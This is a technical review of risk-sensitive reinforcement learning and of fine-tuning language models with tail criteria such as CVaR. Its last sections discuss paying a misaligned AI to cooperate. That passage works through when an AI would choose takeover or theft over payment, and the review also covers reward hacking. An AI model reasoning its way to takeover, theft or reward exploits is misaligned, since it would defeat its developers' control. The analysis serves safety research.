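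The learned distributions also show how an agent's caution changes during an episode. An agent that optimises static CVaR keeps its original benchmark throughout. Its effective CVaR level at any point is the probability that its final return will be at or below that benchmark. In one trading episode, an agent trained at level 0.5 had a benchmark of 0.874. Its effective level fell to 0.168 after an early gain, reached 0.819 near the end, and was zero at the last step, when it had already earned 0.962. Someone monitoring the agent could use the effective level to notice when it is about to act more or less cautiously than the level it was trained at suggests.

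### Learning quantiles level by level

Hau and colleagues optimise a static quantile without a model of the environment. They adapt Q-learning, a classic method that stores a value for each state and action and corrects it after each observed transition. Their table has an extra dimension, the quantile level. The entry q(s, τ, a) is the highest τ quantile of the remaining return that the agent can achieve from state s if it starts with action a. The entries satisfy

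q(s, τ, a) = the τ quantile of r + γ · max over a′ of q(s′, u, a′),

where s′ is the random next state and u is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. A quantile at a random level is simply a random draw from the distribution, so the next state's entries, taken together, serve as a distribution of later returns. The program can learn q by quantile regression from observed transitions. QR-DQN, by contrast, picks one action per state and uses that action's whole distribution.

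In the coin task, the best achievable quantile after tails is $40 at levels up to 0.5, where Safe is better, and $100 at higher levels, where Risky is better. After heads, it is $1,000 at every level. Mixing the two gives $40 for the lowest quarter of levels, $100 for the next quarter and $1,000 for the rest, so the best 0.5 quantile at the start is $100. To achieve it, the agent remembers the $100 target. After tails, it looks up the lowest level at which it can still reach $100, which is just above 0.5, and takes Risky.

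This method doesn't work for CVaR, because each level may use a different action but an agent can take only one. Averaging the lower half of the combined curve at the start gives 70, but the best CVaR any policy achieves is 50.

The experiments cover seven small tasks with a horizon of 100 steps, including two inventory problems, a gambling problem and a walk along a cliff. The table gives the 0.25 quantile of the return. The scores for the quantile method come from a version that is given the probabilities and uses 4,096 levels.

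| Task | Static quantile | Per-step quantile | Nested quantile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walk | −9.11 | −9.20 | −86.10 | −9.72 |
| Inventory 1 | 237.05 | 234.75 | 202.49 | 234.60 |
| Inventory 2 | 968.31 | 953.00 | 953.00 | 957.45 |
| Machine replacement | −2.84 | −18.21 | −20.00 | −2.95 |
| Population control | −14,349 | −14,349 | −14,349 | −15,078 |
| River swim | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.8 |
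| Gambler's ruin | 4.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.14 |

The static method is best or tied for best on every task. It ties with several others on population control and river swim, so Hau and colleagues overstate their result when they claim it outperforms all other algorithms on all tasks. On three of the seven tasks, applying the quantile at each step gives a worse 0.25 quantile than ignoring risk and maximising the mean. On machine replacement, for example, the per-step rule scores −18.21, while maximising the mean scores −2.95.

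Because the tasks are small, Hau and colleagues can compute an upper bound on what any policy could achieve. On the second inventory problem the bound is 970.08, so the static method's 968.31 is within 0.2% of the best possible score. In further tests, the version that learns from samples came to agree with the one that knows the probabilities, though these tests used only 256 levels. Keeping a separate entry for each level at every state and action multiplies the size of the table, and these experiments don't show how well the method works when a neural network has to replace the table.

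### Learning from the worst episodes

Policy gradient methods don't need a table or a Bellman equation. They run the current policy for a batch of episodes and adjust its parameters θ so that actions from better episodes become more likely. For CVaR, the adjustment uses only the worst episodes. With N episodes, returns Rᵢ and an estimated α quantile q̂, the gradient is approximately

(1/(αN)) · Σ over episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q̂ of (Rᵢ − q̂) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

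where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action that the policy took at step t, and ∇ is the direction in θ that increases it fastest. Since Rᵢ − q̂ is never positive, the update makes the actions in bad episodes less likely, in proportion to how far the episode fell below the threshold.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, explain why this method learns slowly. In one of their tests, α = 0.1 and each batch has 20 episodes, so the agent discards 18 of them. If q̂ is the second-lowest return, the second-worst episode also has zero weight, and the update uses only one episode. To learn from 20 tail episodes at a time, the agent would have to run 200.

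The agent also never directly reinforces what went well, which is why CVaR is prone to "blindness to success". If the worst episodes all have the same return, every Rᵢ − q̂ is zero and the agent learns nothing from the batch. This is common early in training, when an unskilled agent keeps failing in the same way.

Researchers have tried several remedies. In 2022, Greenberg and others generated more of the dangerous episodes, which requires control over the environment's randomness. In 2024, Luo and others mixed the cautious policy with a risk-neutral one, which helps mainly when the two would act alike in most states. In 2025, Mead and others proposed return capping, which counts each episode's return only up to a benchmark. Every episode then contributes to learning, but the method needs the right benchmark in advance.

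CVaR is the average of the quantiles below level α. Luo and Delage use this to estimate its gradient from a learned set of quantiles, which all episodes help to train. They then take a weighted average of this estimate and the one described above, which uses only the worst episodes. The objective is still CVaR. The policy sees only the current state, without a running total of rewards, so it may miss the best policy for static CVaR. They also have no proof that the quantile part converges.

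They compared the method with the plain CVaR gradient, return capping and other remedies on three tasks, with ten training runs each.

- **Maze.** Each step costs 1 and the goal pays 10. The shortest route passes through a square with random noise of standard deviation 30. The plain CVaR gradient failed to learn a sensible policy because its worst returns were all alike. Return capping reached high returns but didn't always settle on the cautious route, while the new method did so quickly.
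- **Lunar Lander.** Landing on the right half of the ground adds noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. Only the new method came close to always landing on the left, and it had the highest CVaR at 0.2.
- **Inverted pendulum.** The agent balances a pole on a cart, and the reward is noisy on one side of the track. The plain CVaR gradient avoided the noise but learned slowly. Return capping learned fast but didn't reliably avoid it. The new method did both.

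Luo and Delage chose these tasks because the cautious behaviour is easy to recognise. It is also easy to justify. In the maze, the noise lowers the average of the worst tenth of returns by about 53 points, while each extra step on the longer route lowers the return by one point. In Lunar Lander, the noise doesn't change the mean, so landing on the left need not reduce the average return. The results show that the method learns an obvious form of caution faster than the competing methods, but they don't test whether it balances caution against average return well when caution lowers that average substantially.

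The experiments also do not test rare disasters, where the method may have a weakness. The value network stores ten quantiles, the lowest at level 0.05. In the maze, where α = 0.1, this is the only stored level inside the tail. In the other two tasks, the weight on the ordinary CVaR gradient starts at one half and later falls to zero, after which the agent's only information about the tail comes from the quantiles at 0.05 and 0.15. These are probably enough for bell-shaped noise, since a wide spread affects every low quantile, but a crash in one episode out of a hundred would hardly move either of them. More quantiles would help, as would keeping some weight on the CVaR gradient, because its size depends on how bad the worst episodes are.

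### Prospect-theoretic objectives

A designer may want an agent to weigh risks as people do, rather than simply to avoid disasters. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, is a widely used description of how people choose. It measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, gives losses more weight than gains of the same size, and distorts probabilities so that rare events count for more than they should. For gains alone, with utility equal to money, the value of a return X is

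∫ w(P(X > z)) dz, from 0 upwards,

which is rank-dependent utility with w as the risk function. Losses have a similar term with its own weighting function.

Lepel and Barakat (2025), in *A Prospect-Theoretic Policy Gradient Algorithm for Behavioral Alignment in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a policy gradient for this objective. It looks like the ordinary one, except that an episode with return R receives the score

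φ(R) = ∫₀ᴿ w′(P(X > z)) dz

in place of R, where w′ is the slope of w. Each extra dollar counts according to how many episodes earn at least that much. With w(p) = p², a dollar that 90% of episodes reach counts 1.8 times, and one that only 10% reach counts 0.2 times. The program estimates these shares by sorting the returns of a batch of episodes. If w has a positive slope everywhere, good episodes still contribute to learning, unlike under CVaR. The theorem requires w to be smooth, so it doesn't cover quantiles, for which w is a step.

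They also prove that the best policy may have to be random. In a single choice, randomising gains nothing under the mean, CVaR or a quantile, but it can help under probability weighting. Suppose w rises steeply from 0 to 0.5 over the first 10% of probability and then in a straight line to 1, so the best tenth of outcomes gets half the weight. A sure $80 is worth 80, and Risky, a 50% chance of $100, is worth 100 × w(0.5) = 72.2. If the agent takes Risky one time in five, it gets $100 with probability 10%, $80 with probability 80% and nothing otherwise. This mixture is worth 80 × w(0.9) + 20 × w(0.1) = 85.6, more than either option alone, because it includes a small chance of $100 that the agent overweights.

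Many value-based methods, including QR-DQN, end up with one fixed action per state, so when the best policy for a non-expected-utility objective is randomized, they can miss it however long they train. A policy gradient method adjusts action probabilities and can settle on a mixture of actions.

Lepel and Barakat compared their algorithm with one from 2016 that perturbs the policy's parameters at random and measures how the estimated value changes. On square grids 3, 5 and 9 cells wide, the older algorithm performed worse as the grid grew, while theirs was less affected. In a traffic task, a car could take fast roads through a city centre at the risk of long delays. The route it learned depended on the utility and weighting functions, and cautious agents avoided the centre.

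A third task was to manage a household's solar power and battery over 24 hours, using recorded electricity prices. The cautious agent kept most of its electricity until the end of the day, while the risk-seeking one sold heavily when prices were high and sometimes had to buy power back later. The experimenters gave all of these agents their utility and weighting functions. The simulations therefore test whether an agent can act on a given attitude to risk, not whether a designer could measure a real household's attitude accurately enough to use it.

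## Fine-tuning experiments that put tail criteria into language models' training

A language model's outcomes are pieces of text, and it often trains on a reward that another model has learned from people's judgements, whereas an experimenter wrote the rewards for the simulated agents. Since 2024 several research groups have put CVaR and related criteria into language models' training, mostly to make harmful answers rarer. The groups differ in whether they take the tail over, for example, the answers to one prompt, all answers to all prompts, or single words, and this choice largely determines what their results mean.

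### Training on a learned reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements. Under the usual Bradley-Terry formula, people prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability

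1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))),

so an answer that scores 2 points higher should win 88% of its comparisons. Finally, the developers train the language model π to score highly without moving far from the model they started with, the reference model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write the objective as the average over prompts x and answers y of

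G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

The second term penalises answers that the trained model gives more often than the reference model does. Its average is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

Even this ordinary objective isn't quite an expected utility. Its best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). For example, if the reference model gives two answers equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1, the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. An expected utility maximiser would always give it. The mixing comes from the penalty, not from caution.

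### What the tail covers

Suppose users send two prompts equally often. The model's answers to a cooking question score 8 half the time and 10 otherwise. Its answers to a request for help with a poisoning score 0 half the time and 6 otherwise. The CVaR at α = 0.25 depends on which distribution we take the tail of.

| Tail taken over | CVaR | CVaR if all cooking answers score 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to each prompt separately, then averaged over prompts | 4 | 5 |
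| All answers to all prompts | 0 | 0 |
| Prompts, each represented by its average score | 3 | 3 |

Better cooking answers count only in the first row. A designer who mainly wants to prevent disasters would probably choose one of the others.

The tail in the first row exists only because a language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities it computes for every possible next token. If a product always uses the most likely token, each prompt has a single answer, so the CVaR for that prompt equals the mean. Dangerous prompts are still dangerous, but calculating a measure for each prompt separately and then averaging the results can hide them among the harmless ones.

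Pooling all answers has a different weakness. The pooled tail depends on how the reward model scores answers to different prompts relative to each other, which it does not learn directly because people only compared answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no Bradley-Terry prediction for these comparisons, but it may move those answers out of the tail.

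### The worst answers to each prompt

Sapana Chaudhary and others brought CVaR into RLHF in 2024. Liu and colleagues describe the method as sampling answers, ranking them by reward and updating the model on the low-scoring ones. The objective is the CVaR of G over the answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts. Developers have to fix α before training, so they must train a separate model for each level of caution.

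Liu and colleagues instead make the risk level, α, an input, so that one model can be more or less cautious. In each round they draw a prompt and a risk level, sample 32 answers, and apply the benchmark formula for CVaR. A small network predicts the benchmark. The language model has five sets of small adjustments to its attention layers, the parts that relate words to one another, and another small network mixes these sets according to α. In the smallest model, this adds about 1% more parameters. Stating the risk level in the prompt worked less well.

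In theory, however, α should make no difference here. Under the policy that maximizes the ordinary average, the penalty exactly offsets the differences in reward, so every answer has the same G. In the example with two answers, G is 1 − log(0.73/0.5) = 0.62 for the better answer and 0 − log(0.27/0.5) = 0.62 for the worse one. Because G is the same for every answer, its CVaR equals its mean. No policy's CVaR can exceed its own mean, and no policy has a higher mean than this one, so this policy is best at every α.

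The risk level can therefore matter only when a model falls short of this optimum, for example because it is small or its training ended early. If the penalty were moved outside the CVaR, the optimum would depend on the risk level. In the same example at α = 0.5, the best policy would then give the better answer 88% of the time instead of 73%.

The experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and two larger ones. The three tasks were answering prompts from 19 categories of harm, completing film reviews positively, and continuing text without toxic language. A separate scoring model graded the answers for each task. Liu and colleagues sampled 64 answers per test prompt and averaged the lowest scores. The table gives their results for Pythia-70M, where higher numbers are always better. In the last row, the input α matches the share of answers in the column.

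| Training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.460 | −0.400 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| α as input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

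The comparison includes no model trained on the plain average, so the model trained at 0.9 serves as a substitute. On film reviews, training at 0.1 lowers the average of the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79, which suggests a real tradeoff. On the other two tasks, training at 0.1 improves even this broad average.

The input also changes the model's behaviour. When Liu and colleagues raised it from 0.16 to 0.46 on the harmlessness task, the average score of the worst 20% of answers fell from 8.55 to 6.12. In one example, a user asks how to poison their boss. The model refuses at both α = 0.2 and α = 0.8, but it suggests talking to the boss at 0.2 and recommends having a licensed professional supervise any attempt at 0.8.

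These numbers need checking. Film review scores are probabilities, so they can't exceed 1. But for the model trained at 0.9, the worst 40% of answers average 0.49 and the worst 60% average 0.69, so the answers in between would have to average (0.6 × 0.69 − 0.4 × 0.49)/0.2 = 1.09.

The results for the larger models are also strangely regular. Liu and colleagues trained models at five fixed levels and tested each at four, which gives 20 scores per task. Pythia-2.8B scores higher than Pythia-70M by exactly 0.05 in all 20 harmlessness results, 0.01 in all 20 film review results, and 0.005 in all 20 toxicity results. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 18 of the 20 harmlessness scores are 0.11 higher and the other two are 0.12 higher. The gaps between separate training runs would normally vary much more, especially since the reported standard deviations between runs on the harmlessness task are around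 0.2. Until someone reproduces the results, the larger models add little independent evidence.

### The whole distribution of safety costs

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Very safe answers can therefore offset very harmful ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) replaces the limit on the average with a condition on the whole distribution of costs, pooled over prompts and answers.

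Their starting point is first-order stochastic dominance. In terms of costs, a new model improves on the reference model in this sense if every quantile of its costs is at least as low. Any expected utility maximiser who prefers lower costs approves of such a change, and so does anyone who uses CVaR or a quantile, so the condition takes no side in the dispute over independence. But many pairs of distributions can't be ranked in this way, because each is lower at some quantiles. Chittepu and colleagues therefore require a minimum total improvement:

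∫₀¹ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where Q_ref and Q_new are the quantiles of the two models' costs and w(q) is a weight. Equal weights target the average cost. Putting all the weight on the highest costs targets CVaR.

The condition counts only the quantiles that improve. Suppose all the reference model's answers have a cost of 0, while 95% of the new model's answers have a cost of −20 and 5% have a cost of 100. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.95 × 20 = 19. With all the weight on the worst tenth, it is 0.5 × 20 = 10, because half of that tenth improves by 20. The new model meets a requirement of κ = 10 under either weighting, even though the average cost of its worst tenth has risen from 0 to 40. Chittepu and colleagues say that the guarantee holds fully only if no quantile gets worse, and that deteriorations typically shrink towards zero as training converges.

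The training signal has a related weakness. An answer gets credit for each stored quantile that its cost doesn't exceed. If its cost exceeds all of them, it gets no credit, so the safety term is the same whether the answer is bad or catastrophic.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. The baselines were Safe RLHF and the reference model. The table shows results for some of the weightings, averaged over three training runs. The third column gives each model's reduction in average cost, scaled so that Safe RLHF's is 100. A positive number in the fourth column means that the model beats Safe RLHF on the criterion it was trained for, but the units differ between rows. The last column uses HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers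 was less harmful.

| Weighting | Safe answers | Reduction in average cost | Gain on own criterion | HarmBench wins / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | 100 | – | – |
| Equal | 92 ± 5% | 106 | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 38% / 40% |
| Linear | 94 ± 3% | 95 | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 34% / 29% |
| Power | 96 ± 1% | 98 | 9.5 ± 8.7 | 30% / 21% |
| Exponential | 96 ± 1% | 107 | 22.2 ± 10.0 | 28% / 20% |
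| CVaR | 97% | 92 | 56.6 ± 10.4 | 29% / 25% |
| One quantile | 88 ± 10% | 53 | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 40% / 32% |

The CVaR objective lowers the cost of the worst answers, as intended, and gives up about 8% of Safe RLHF's reduction in average cost. The quantile objective achieves only about half of that reduction and doesn't reliably lower even the quantile it targets. The models trained with equal weights or the quantile objective don't consistently give safe answers more often than the baselines, although Chittepu and colleagues claim that their models do.

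Some weightings also reduce helpfulness. The models trained with CVaR, quantile and linear weights give the more helpful answer less often than Safe RLHF does, according to the reward model. Power and exponential weights roughly match Safe RLHF. These weights increase steadily towards the worst costs and reach zero, if at all, only at the best end of the distribution, so good answers still contribute to learning. This fits the simulations, in which a mixture of the mean and CVaR often did better than CVaR alone.

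### Tokens and drift from the reference model

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), uses a tail criterion for something other than harm. It builds on direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Let y_w be the answer people preferred and y_l the other one. DPO computes

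u = β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

and minimises −log(1/(1 + exp(−u))). This makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one.

Zhang and colleagues subtract from u a term for drift. The drift along an answer is

D = Σₜ Φ(log[π_ref(z)/π(z)]),

where the sum runs over the positions in the answer, z is a possible next token drawn from the reference model, and Φ is a risk measure. If Φ is the mean, D is a sum of KL divergences, and an earlier method called TDPO already used it. Zhang and colleagues use CVaR or the entropic measure instead. This is a nested criterion, with each token as a step. In text generation, though, the only randomness from one step to the next is the model's own choice of token, so the method doesn't guard against uncertain events in the world.

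It's not entirely clear which tail the paper refers to. Its derivation requires a concave risk measure, which emphasises low values when applied to rewards, but its discussion of the loss describes CVaR as convex, which would fit an emphasis on high costs.

They trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews, and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on 170,000 dialogues labelled with people's preferences. Compared with TDPO, their models mostly drifted less while predicting people's preferences about as well or better. Since they measured the accuracy of these predictions, the results don't show how much average reward the method gives up.

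Zhang and colleagues also compared answers with those of a version of GPT-4. Their two variants won 53.5% and 52.1% of comparisons, against 51.1% for DPO and 52.2% for the better version of TDPO, with margins of error of nearly two points. Correcting for answer length widened the gap, to 53.9% and 55.7% against at most 53.0% for the other methods. The judge was an older open model with 12 billion parameters. Nearly every method beat GPT-4 more than half the time, even though the trained models were far smaller, so the judge probably couldn't assess quality well.

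The study offers little direct evidence on whether its method prevents harm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be fully effective against toxic or harmful content, and recommend combining it with a separate model of costs. A model that stays close to its reference model also keeps any flaws the reference model has.

### A prospect-theoretic loss

One of the baselines in that study was Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and others published in 2024 and which is named after the founders of prospect theory. Its formula is closer to expected utility than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they describe it as modelling human decisions that don't aim at maximising utility.

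KTO learns from single answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. Let ρ = log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] measure how much likelier training has made an answer, and let z₀ be a reference point, which KTO estimates from the average drift of the model. With the S-shaped function σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), the value of an example is

- λ_D · σ(β(ρ − z₀)) if the answer is desirable;
- λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − ρ)) if it is undesirable.

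KTO maximises the average value over the training examples. The constants λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of example counts.

The function σ is concave above the reference point and convex below it, like the value function in prospect theory. With β = 1, raising ρ for a desirable answer from z₀ to z₀ + 2 adds 0.38 to σ, while another 2 points add only 0.10. A curved value function is compatible with expected utility. Prospect theory violates independence because it weights probabilities, which KTO does not do. With the reference point held fixed, the value of a mixture of two sets of examples is the average of their values, as independence requires. Lepel and Barakat's objective from the previous section does weight probabilities, so it departs from expected utility.

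KTO's reference point moves as the model changes, so no single utility function describes the whole of training, but each update treats the reference point as a constant. The function's input is a ratio of probabilities, not anyone's payoff. KTO therefore maximises an average, using a curve taken from psychology, and its success wouldn't show that a model should weigh gambles as people do.

### Hard questions and exploration

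*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tail criterion to improve reasoning. The training tasks are ones where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming. The usual method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Ren and colleagues argue that this concentrates learning on answers the model already gives often and neglects rare but useful lines of reasoning. The model's answers then become too uniform, a problem called entropy collapse, and it stops discovering new solutions.

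RiskPO replaces average reward with a Mixed Value-at-Risk objective, which weights regions of the reward distribution differently. It emphasizes the low end by strengthening the training signal from challenging questions. It also groups questions into bundles.

Bundles help because a tail criterion applied to single questions gives the model nothing to learn from on the hardest ones. A single question scores 0 or 1, so its CVaR at 0.2 stays at 0 until the model's success rate passes 80%. If the model solves each of four questions half the time, the bundle scores between 0 and 4, and the worst fifth of bundle scores averages about 0.69. Any improvement on any of the four questions raises this average.

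Ren and colleagues prove that their "risk-averse update" reduces entropy collapse. They report consistent gains over GRPO in mathematics, code and tasks that combine text with images, whether the model gets one attempt at each problem or several.

When answers can only be right or wrong, training with CVaR does not make a model cautious in the sense of giving up some average performance to avoid bad outcomes. No such trade exists, because every sensible criterion favours a higher chance of being right. A model that could do its best on each question separately would have the same best policy under the mean and under CVaR. Real models have limited capacity and training, so it matters that the criterion changes which questions drive learning.

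More exploration also makes the model's behaviour less cautious, because its answers become more varied and include more unusual ones. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in eight independent attempts about 83% of the time. Scoring the model on whether any attempt succeeds rewards its best attempt, whereas a safety criterion would be based on the worst one.

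### When the reward model is wrong

The safety-focused methods depend on the reward or cost model scoring the worst answers correctly, which may be where it is least reliable. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and a cost model detects 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then gives its worst scores to 9 harmful answers and about 10 harmless ones. A developer who trains on the worst 2% is training mostly on this group, about half of which are false alarms. Each false alarm makes up one-twentieth of this tail, compared with one-thousandth of an average over all the answers.

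The problem can get worse as training makes harmful answers rarer. If only one of the 1,000 answers is still harmful and false alarms are as common as before, about 92% of the flagged answers are harmless. The model may then learn to avoid, for example, medical vocabulary or blunt language instead of harm. Harmful answers that the cost model misses stay outside the tail, so CVaR excludes them.

Training on the average also has a weakness, because scores that are wrongly high can distort it. If a flaw in the reward model gives 1% of answers a score 1,000 points too high, the mean rises by 10, while the CVaR at 0.1 doesn't change if those answers already scored above the worst tenth. A tail criterion therefore gives less reward for discovering rare exploits. It offers no protection once the model can use an exploit in every answer, because then even its worst answers score well.

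The same trade-off appears when someone deliberately corrupts the feedback. Suppose every answer deserves a score of 1 and someone changes 1% of the scores to 0. The mean falls to 0.99, but the CVaR at 0.05 falls to 0.8. In general, corrupting a share ε of the scores can move the CVaR at level α by up to ε/α times their range, if ε is below α. The 0.05 quantile is harder to corrupt, and stays at 1 in this example, because it doesn't depend on the size of rare losses. For the same reason, it is a poor guard against disasters.

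A developer could use several reward models and apply the tail criterion across their scores for each answer. If five models had the error rates above and their errors were independent, rejecting every answer that at least one model flagged would miss almost no harmful answers but would wrongly reject nearly 5% of harmless ones. Rejecting only the answers that a majority flagged would miss about 1% of harmful answers and almost never reject a harmless one. However, reward models trained on the same comparisons will share many errors, and combining the models cannot correct an error they all make.

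The evidence from outside judges is mixed. Liu and colleagues had Gemma, a language model not used in the training, rate the safety of answers. On the harmlessness task, Gemma never rated the untrained model's answers safer than their model's, which suggests that training did more than improve scores from the cost model it used. But all the other trained models in the comparison also used CVaR, so the test doesn't show whether tail training is more or less vulnerable to errors than ordinary training.

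Chittepu and colleagues come closer to testing this by comparing CVaR with Safe RLHF's limit on average cost. The cost model used in training classified 97% of CVaR's answers as safe, against 93% of Safe RLHF's. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to HarmBench prompts, CVaR won 29% of comparisons and lost 25%, a gap well within the variation between training runs. Some of CVaR's advantage may be specific to the cost model, but the prompts also changed, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A direct test would corrupt a known share of the feedback, then train one model on the mean and another on CVaR, using the same data for both.

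Liu and colleagues list reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, among the limitations of their work. They propose having people score a set of answers to each prompt and averaging the lowest scores. People make mistakes too, so the lowest scores would again tend to be too low. A second group of people could rescore the selected answers, which would remove this bias from the estimate. This would be expensive, because the first group would have to read all 64 answers to a prompt to find the worst 13.

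## Fine-tuning experiments that give language models risk-averse preferences

Developers can train a language model's attitude to risk directly by presenting it with gambles and reinforcing the choices they want. Training on the worst answers changes what the model writes but gives it no practice in choosing between gambles. Forethought recommends training on gambles as a safety measure, and researchers have tried it on models with up to 31 billion parameters. They trained the models to choose according to the exponential utility function rather than a tail criterion.

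### Paying a misaligned model to cooperate

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Forethought uses the example of a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a system expects its developers to modify it or shut it down once they notice this goal, so it loses little by trying to escape their control and take over. The proposal is to pay the system for its work and let it spend the money mostly as it likes, so that it has something to lose.

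An AI that values resources linearly may require a very large payment not to attempt a takeover. Suppose it thinks that a takeover would succeed with probability 50% and otherwise leave it with nothing, and that there is a 51% chance humans would keep a promise to pay it. The promised payment would then have to exceed 0.50/0.51, or about 98%, of everything it could seize.

With the utility function 1 − exp(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars, the price collapses, because a 50% chance of any sum is worth less than 0.5. A 51% chance of x dollars is worth 0.51 · (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 when

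x > 100 · ln(0.51/0.01) ≈ 393.2.

A 51% chance of $394 therefore beats a 50% chance of the whole universe. More generally, if the AI expects payment with probability p and a successful takeover with probability s, the necessary payment is at most

(1/a) · ln(p/(p − s)),

where a is the degree of risk aversion. At p = 90% this is only $81, and at p = 50.1% it is still only $622. But if p is no higher than s, no payment is enough when the prize is large. The proposal therefore cannot restrain an AI that is nearly certain of winning, and Forethought hopes to use it on earlier and weaker systems, for instance by paying them to reveal their misalignment or to do safety research.

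The $394 is the present value of all future wages, which comes to about 10 cents a day for an AI that discounts the future at 10% a year. Forethought suggests paying tens, hundreds or thousands of times more, in case developers have misjudged the AI's caution or its trust in them.

The AI can also be much less cautious than intended and still cooperate. With a = 0.000001, it is almost risk-neutral about $1,000, but $3.94 million is still enough to get it to cooperate. There is less room for error in the other direction, because an extremely cautious AI prefers small, safe thefts. If it could either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, it would cooperate at a = 0.01 but steal once a exceeded about 0.072.

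### Why the target is an expected utility

Forethought gives four reasons for preferring constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) to alternatives such as rank-dependent utility, but not all of them apply to CVaR and quantiles.

One reason is that exponential utility has an upper bound, so no prize is large enough to outweigh every payment. Rank-dependent utility can also have a bounded utility function, so this is an objection to valuing money linearly, as CVaR and quantile maximisers do. In the takeover example, a CVaR maximiser with a level of 0.49 or below is indifferent between cooperating and rebelling, because the worst 49% of cases pay nothing either way. At levels above 0.5, the CVaR of rebelling grows in proportion to the prize, so the agent rebels if the prize is large enough. It reliably cooperates only at levels above 0.49 and up to 0.5, and the same is true of a quantile maximiser.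 If payment were 95% likely, the range would run from 0.05 to 0.5. A tail criterion can therefore make the agent cooperate reliably, but only if developers know roughly how likely the AI thinks payment and takeover are.

Another reason to use CARA is that a CARA agent does not become more willing to take risks as it gets richer, so its wages will not gradually tempt it to rebel. CARA is the only risk-averse form of expected utility whose rankings ignore money already collected. CVaR and quantile rankings ignore it too, so this is not a reason to prefer CARA to them.

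CARA is also easy to reward accurately, because a trainer does not need to know what other income the AI expects. An independent random income Y multiplies every term exp(−aw) by the same factor, E[exp(−aY)], so rankings stay the same. Under CVaR and quantile objectives, rankings can change. At level 0.5, both rank Safe (a sure $40) above Risky (an even chance of $100 or $0). If the agent also has an even chance of winning $1,000 from an unrelated coin toss, the CVaR is 40 with Safe and 50 with Risky, and the 0.5 quantile is 40 with Safe and 100 with Risky. A trainer who did not know about the coin toss would therefore reward the wrong choice.

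Forethought expects a reflective AI to keep preferences with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because they satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, are not exploitable by the usual money pumps, and withstand arguments that repeated gambles call for risk neutrality. Agents that maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR) or a quantile violate the independence axiom and may abandon their own plans, so a capable AI might find reasons to revise such preferences.

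### Real lotteries and payments tied to reward

Developers could describe the desired attitude to risk in the document that sets out a model's intended character, or fine-tune the model on answers to hypothetical gambles. Forethought also proposes two methods that use real resources. It avoids an invented currency of points because an AI might become cautious about points while remaining willing to gamble for everything else it wants.

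In resource lottery training, developers offer the model a choice, such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They reinforce the option with the higher expected utility, run the lottery, and let the model decide how to spend its winnings. This method works only where the probabilities are clear, and it takes up training time that developers would otherwise use to improve capabilities.

Small stakes also make it hard to tell a risk-averse agent from a risk-neutral one. At a = 0.01, the $10 gamble is worth $4.88 to the target agent, and its mean is $5. Both agents would take the gamble over a sure $4, and their choices would differ only for a sure sum between $4.88 and $5. Milder targets need larger stakes. At a = 0.000001, the two agents' valuations of a gamble for $2,001 differ by about 50 cents. Using real money to teach the mild risk aversion that would still be safe enough for a wealthy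 developer is therefore expensive.

Payment-augmented reinforcement learning pays the model during ordinary training. The reward stays as it was, but the model also receives money and can see how much. Without discounting, developers choose each payment so that

u(money after the step) − u(money before the step) = β · reward,

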